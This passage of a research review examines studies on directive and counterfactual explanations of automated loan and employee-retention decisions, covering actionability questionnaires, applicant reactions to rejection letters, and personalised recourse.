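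Singh and colleagues acknowledge that all the evidence for semi-protected features in the 2021 study comes from Evan's scenario. They also note that fifteen scenarios cannot cover everything that might affect people's preferences, and that the pandemic kept them from running the study in a laboratory, where they could have asked participants what they meant. They collected no background information about the participants, but they cite figures showing that 68% of Mechanical Turk workers earned less than $40,000, so many of the 54 participants may have had incomes close to Evan's. However, the participants answered as his loan officer, choosing what to send him, and the researchers didn't ask how they would feel about receiving it or test whether it would help them get a loan.

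## The 2023 article and later tests, to 2026

The 2023 journal article by Singh and colleagues includes two online studies, one quantitative and one qualitative. Each covered credit scoring and employee satisfaction, while the 2021 study covered only loans.

Participants significantly preferred both generic and specific directive explanations to non-directive ones. The generic form did better here than in the preprint, where only the specific form had a clear lead in first choices. Statistical significance doesn't measure how strong the preference was. Preferences again depended on the individual and on social factors. Singh and colleagues conclude that choosing an explanation requires information about the person who will receive it.

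According to Langer and Valera's *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People’s Reactions to AI-based Decisions* (2024), participants in the article's studies took roles such as loan officer and chose what to tell applicants. Some again found it impolite to tell people to change jobs.

Bhattacharya, Ooge, Stiglic and Verbert also brought the term into healthcare in 2023, when they proposed "directive data-centric explanations" for monitoring the risk of diabetes. Singh and colleagues cite this as a study of directive explanations with expert users. But the explanations were meant for what-if exploration, in which a user changes some values and sees how the prediction changes. That seems closer to an interactive counterfactual than to a plan of named actions.

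### Seven questions about actionability

In their 2024 preprint on assessing actionability, Singh and colleagues propose a test that depends on users. They object to researchers' common habit of calling an explanation actionable because it looks that way to them. They define an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. They adapted this definition from one for patient education materials, and it does not require anyone to carry out the actions.

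To turn it into a questionnaire, they collected 22 questions from existing instruments in fields such as patient education, management research and computer security, and cut them to seven. They recruited 165 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and split them into two groups. One group saw pairs of explanations and chose the "more actionable" of each pair, without a definition of the term. The other group rated single explanations with the seven questions. If the questionnaire works, both groups should rank the explanations in the same order.

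The researchers compared machine-generated counterfactuals and specific directives with a third type of explanation, the *prototype*, which is a real record typical of people with a given outcome. Everyone saw the same prototype for that outcome.

Comparing directives with counterfactuals is more informative than comparing them with a prototype, which is easy to beat because it ignores the person's own record. In the paired choices, 83 people judged directives more actionable than counterfactuals, both for loans (p = 0.003) and for employees (p = 0.04).

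The questionnaire group, 82 people, mostly did not separate the two. These are the p-values for the difference between directives and counterfactuals on each question:

| The information... | Loans | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| is clear and easy to understand | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| helps me understand the reasons for the decision | <0.001 | 0.96 |
| is relevant to my circumstances | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| is socially appropriate | 0.88 | 0.97 |
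| lets me correct misunderstandings about me | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| lets me identify a feasible action | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| lets me break an action into explicit steps | 0.008 | 0.003 |

The result for explicit steps is the most convincing. With seven questions, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.007, and the loan result narrowly misses that threshold. But two separate groups of people produced the same result, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

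The result for reasons is much weaker than its p-value suggests, because its published figures cannot all be correct. The test gives each type of explanation an average rank, and with three ranks, the distance between the highest and the lowest is the sum of the other two distances. All three comparisons on this question could therefore reach their published p-values, 0.002 or lower, only if the overall test statistic were above 45, but the preprint gives 19.7. It also isn't obvious why a directive would explain the reasons for a decision better than a counterfactual, since it adds an action to the counterfactual and not another reason.

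### Identifying a feasible action

Ratings of directives and counterfactuals did not differ significantly in either domain on the question about feasible actions, which is the closest of the seven to Singh's own definition of actionability. Directives should have had their clearest advantage on this question, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not expect the result. One participant explained that counterfactuals might not give specific actions, but that an average person would know how to improve a credit score. Barocas and colleagues made the same point about readers supplying the causal link themselves.

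These results do not establish that directives and counterfactuals are equally good. For loans, directives scored significantly higher than prototypes on this question (p = 0.002), but counterfactuals did not (p = 0.12). This pattern would be expected if directives had a modest advantage that 42 people were too few to reveal. The design also made small differences hard to detect. Each participant rated the three types in three different scenarios, so a low rating for the directive could have been due to its scenario.

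This may partly explain why the first group still chose directives. People who see two explanations of the same decision side by side can notice a small difference that separate ratings would miss. The group may also have taken "actionable" to mean having explicit steps. In their discussion, Singh and colleagues give clarity as an important factor, but their table shows almost no difference in clarity between directives and counterfactuals.

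Participants who imagined being loan applicants did not rate directives as significantly less socially appropriate than counterfactuals, which is reassuring given the complaints about Evan's directives. A few condescending directives could still go unnoticed in an average across scenarios.

Singh and colleagues also report the results for favourable and unfavourable outcomes together, although the 2021 rankings suggest that directives are less useful after an approval. In each domain, two of the four scenarios had a favourable outcome, such as an approved loan. Each participant saw three of the four, so everyone rated at least one explanation of a favourable decision.

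### Advice to Tanya's manager

In the employee scenarios, a supervisor seeks recourse instead of the person the prediction is about. Tanya, 43, has worked at her company for four years and earns $5,300 a month. Work travel has meant more overtime and less time with her colleagues. She is very dissatisfied with her relationships with them and disengaged from her job, and a model with 76% accuracy predicts that she will resign. Participants imagined that they were her supervisor and wanted to keep her from resigning.

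The "unfavourable" decision here is Tanya's own possible decision to leave, which is unfavourable to her employer, though she might be better off resigning. The study can show whether managers find the information useful for keeping staff, but not whether a person can overturn a decision that a machine made about them.

The change of role probably also helped counterfactuals. Telling a manager that Tanya would stay if she did no overtime is almost an instruction, because managers can usually assign less overtime, whereas Evan can't give himself a higher income.

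The three types of explanation did not differ significantly on personal relevance in this domain. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the role, in which the information was about somebody else. They also suggest that social appropriateness matters more to a supervisor, who has to decide how to intervene. This may be true, but the ratings do not support it, since the three types did not differ significantly on social appropriateness either (p = 0.38).

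### Perceived and actual actionability

None of these participants was really applying for a loan or trying to retain an employee. Singh and colleagues therefore say they measured *perceived actionability*, how far people judge that an explanation helps them identify actions. Actual actionability would be people's ability to understand the advice and carry it out. They leave open how closely the two match, and argue that because testing behaviour is difficult, it is worth doing only with a questionnaire that has already shown promise.

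That order of work is reasonable, but there are reasons to expect a gap. One question is whether the information is relevant to "my personal circumstances", but the participants' circumstances were invented details in a table. Julie's directive to pay off her car loan would probably score well on explicit steps even if she couldn't afford it.

Advice that fails could also do harm that a rating would not capture. Langer and Valera warn that someone who follows the advice and is rejected again may react particularly badly.

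### Letters from five banks

Langer and Valera asked 138 participants, about half of whom had applied for a bank loan before, to imagine that AI systems at five banks had each rejected their application for a home loan. Participants read the five rejection letters in random order, and the researchers measured how they felt about the lenders. One letter gave no reason. One cited an insufficient bank balance, and another an insufficient monthly income. The other two said that the applicant would have a higher chance of approval in future if they earned 10% more or if they asked for a loan 10% smaller.

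After each letter, participants rated it on scales from 1 to 5. The averages below follow from the published regression coefficients:

| Letter | Perceived actionability | Attractiveness of the bank |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 1.71 | 2.04 |
| A reason only (average of two letters) | 3.12 | 2.72 |
| Increase income by 10% | 3.55 | 3.20 |
| Reduce the loan by 10% | 3.94 | 3.00 |

Giving any reason made the largest difference. This matters for judging reforms because American lenders already have to give reasons much like the two in these letters. Letters that also told people what to change brought a smaller but consistent further gain, including in ratings of fairness and two kinds of justice. Langer and Valera point out that the extra detail may have helped people understand the model, so actionability may not fully explain the gain.

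Although the experiment did not compare directives with counterfactuals, the letter about income works like a counterfactual, and the letter about the loan amount is closer to a directive in Singh's sense, because a person can simply ask for less. Participants found the loan-amount letter more actionable, but they found the bank that sent it less attractive than the one that wanted a higher income. Langer and Valera had predicted that they would find it more attractive. In hindsight, they suggest that participants imagined needing the full amount, so a bank telling them to ask for less was unappealing.

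In the 2021 study, by contrast, most participants preferred the directive telling Paul to ask for less money. But they were playing the loan officer, who would not have to manage with less. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the role caused the difference in preferences, but that difference is a good reason not to assume that applicants want the advice others would choose for them.

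### Fitting the advice to the person

If people differ this much, a lender could ask applicants what they are able to change. The main study by Choudhury and colleagues tested whether the answers are useful. In a first video interview, 41 participants read 25 loan rejections and chose which of two counterfactuals they would be more willing to act on. From these choices, the researchers estimated a weight wᵢ for each feature i, which is higher if the person is more reluctant to change it. They then measured the distance from the original record x to a counterfactual x′ as

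Σᵢ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / Rangeᵢ

In an invented example, one option raises income by 10% of its range and another cuts the loan by 20% of its range. Without weights, the distances are 0.10 and 0.20, so the higher income is nearer. For someone with a weight of 3 on income and 1 on the loan, the distances become 0.30 and 0.20, so the smaller loan is nearer.

In a second interview, participants chose between the option that was nearer by their own weights and the one that was nearer without weights. They chose the personalised option 80.2% of the time on average, and only two of the 41 preferred the unweighted option in most scenarios.

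The interviewers also increased the required changes step by step until participants refused. One said they could not realistically raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Evan needs a 40% increase, so for someone like this participant, his counterfactual would amount to advice to change jobs, which many people found condescending.

These limits ruled out most of the alternatives. Participants found both options acceptable in only 32 of 369 scenarios, so offering an applicant two counterfactuals may often give them one usable option or none. A person's weights correctly predicted their choice in 27 of those 32 scenarios, although Choudhury and colleagues had developed this prediction method from the same study.

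Participants in the study stated their preferences between counterfactuals, but they saw no directives and took no actions. The study still supports one part of Singh's planning model, the idea that action costs differ between people with the same record.

People can prefer a suitable option without reacting better to a rejection. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises several experiments that complicate the case for personalisation. In a 2025 study by Uth and colleagues, people were more satisfied when they could express preferences, but following those preferences did not consistently improve their reactions, so part of the benefit may come from being asked. Koh and colleagues found in 2024 that people benefited more from ruling out changes or setting limits than from ranking their priorities, which took more mental effort. In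 a 2025 study by Tominaga and colleagues, higher perceived actionability was associated with greater acceptance of the decision only when actionability was low to begin with. If that holds for directives, adding explicit steps may not help much once people already see something they could do.

In their own experiments, Budde and colleagues examined a different problem, that the limits on what an applicant can change may leave nothing to recommend. They used partly synthetic loan data with four features that people could in principle change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They randomly restricted which of these each simulated person could change, then used a search with full knowledge of the causal relationships to look for changes that would get the loan approved and produce a record at least as plausible as the original.

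| Features each person can change | Share with a successful recommendation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 96% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 1 | 22% |

A faster method, which treated plausibility as a goal rather than a requirement, found an approved record for 84% of people who could change only one feature. But only about a quarter of its recommendations in that case were plausible, so a lender using it would be telling many of the other people to match a profile that few real applicants have.

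Asking people to rank the features by difficulty, without letting them exclude any, caused fewer failures. But 39% to 49% of people still got advice from the full search to change the feature they had ranked hardest, compared with 61% when the search ignored their rankings. This advice is acceptable if the change is merely inconvenient but useless if it is impossible, so a lender would have to ask people which changes are inconvenient and which are impossible.

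No humans took part in these simulations, and real applicants' limits are unlikely to be random. Budde and colleagues explored this by giving different groups different limits. In one version, they assigned race at random, so it was unrelated to income or any other feature, but made it affect which features people could change. The recommendations still differed in difficulty and plausibility between the groups. An audit that assumed everyone could make the same changes would have missed these gaps.
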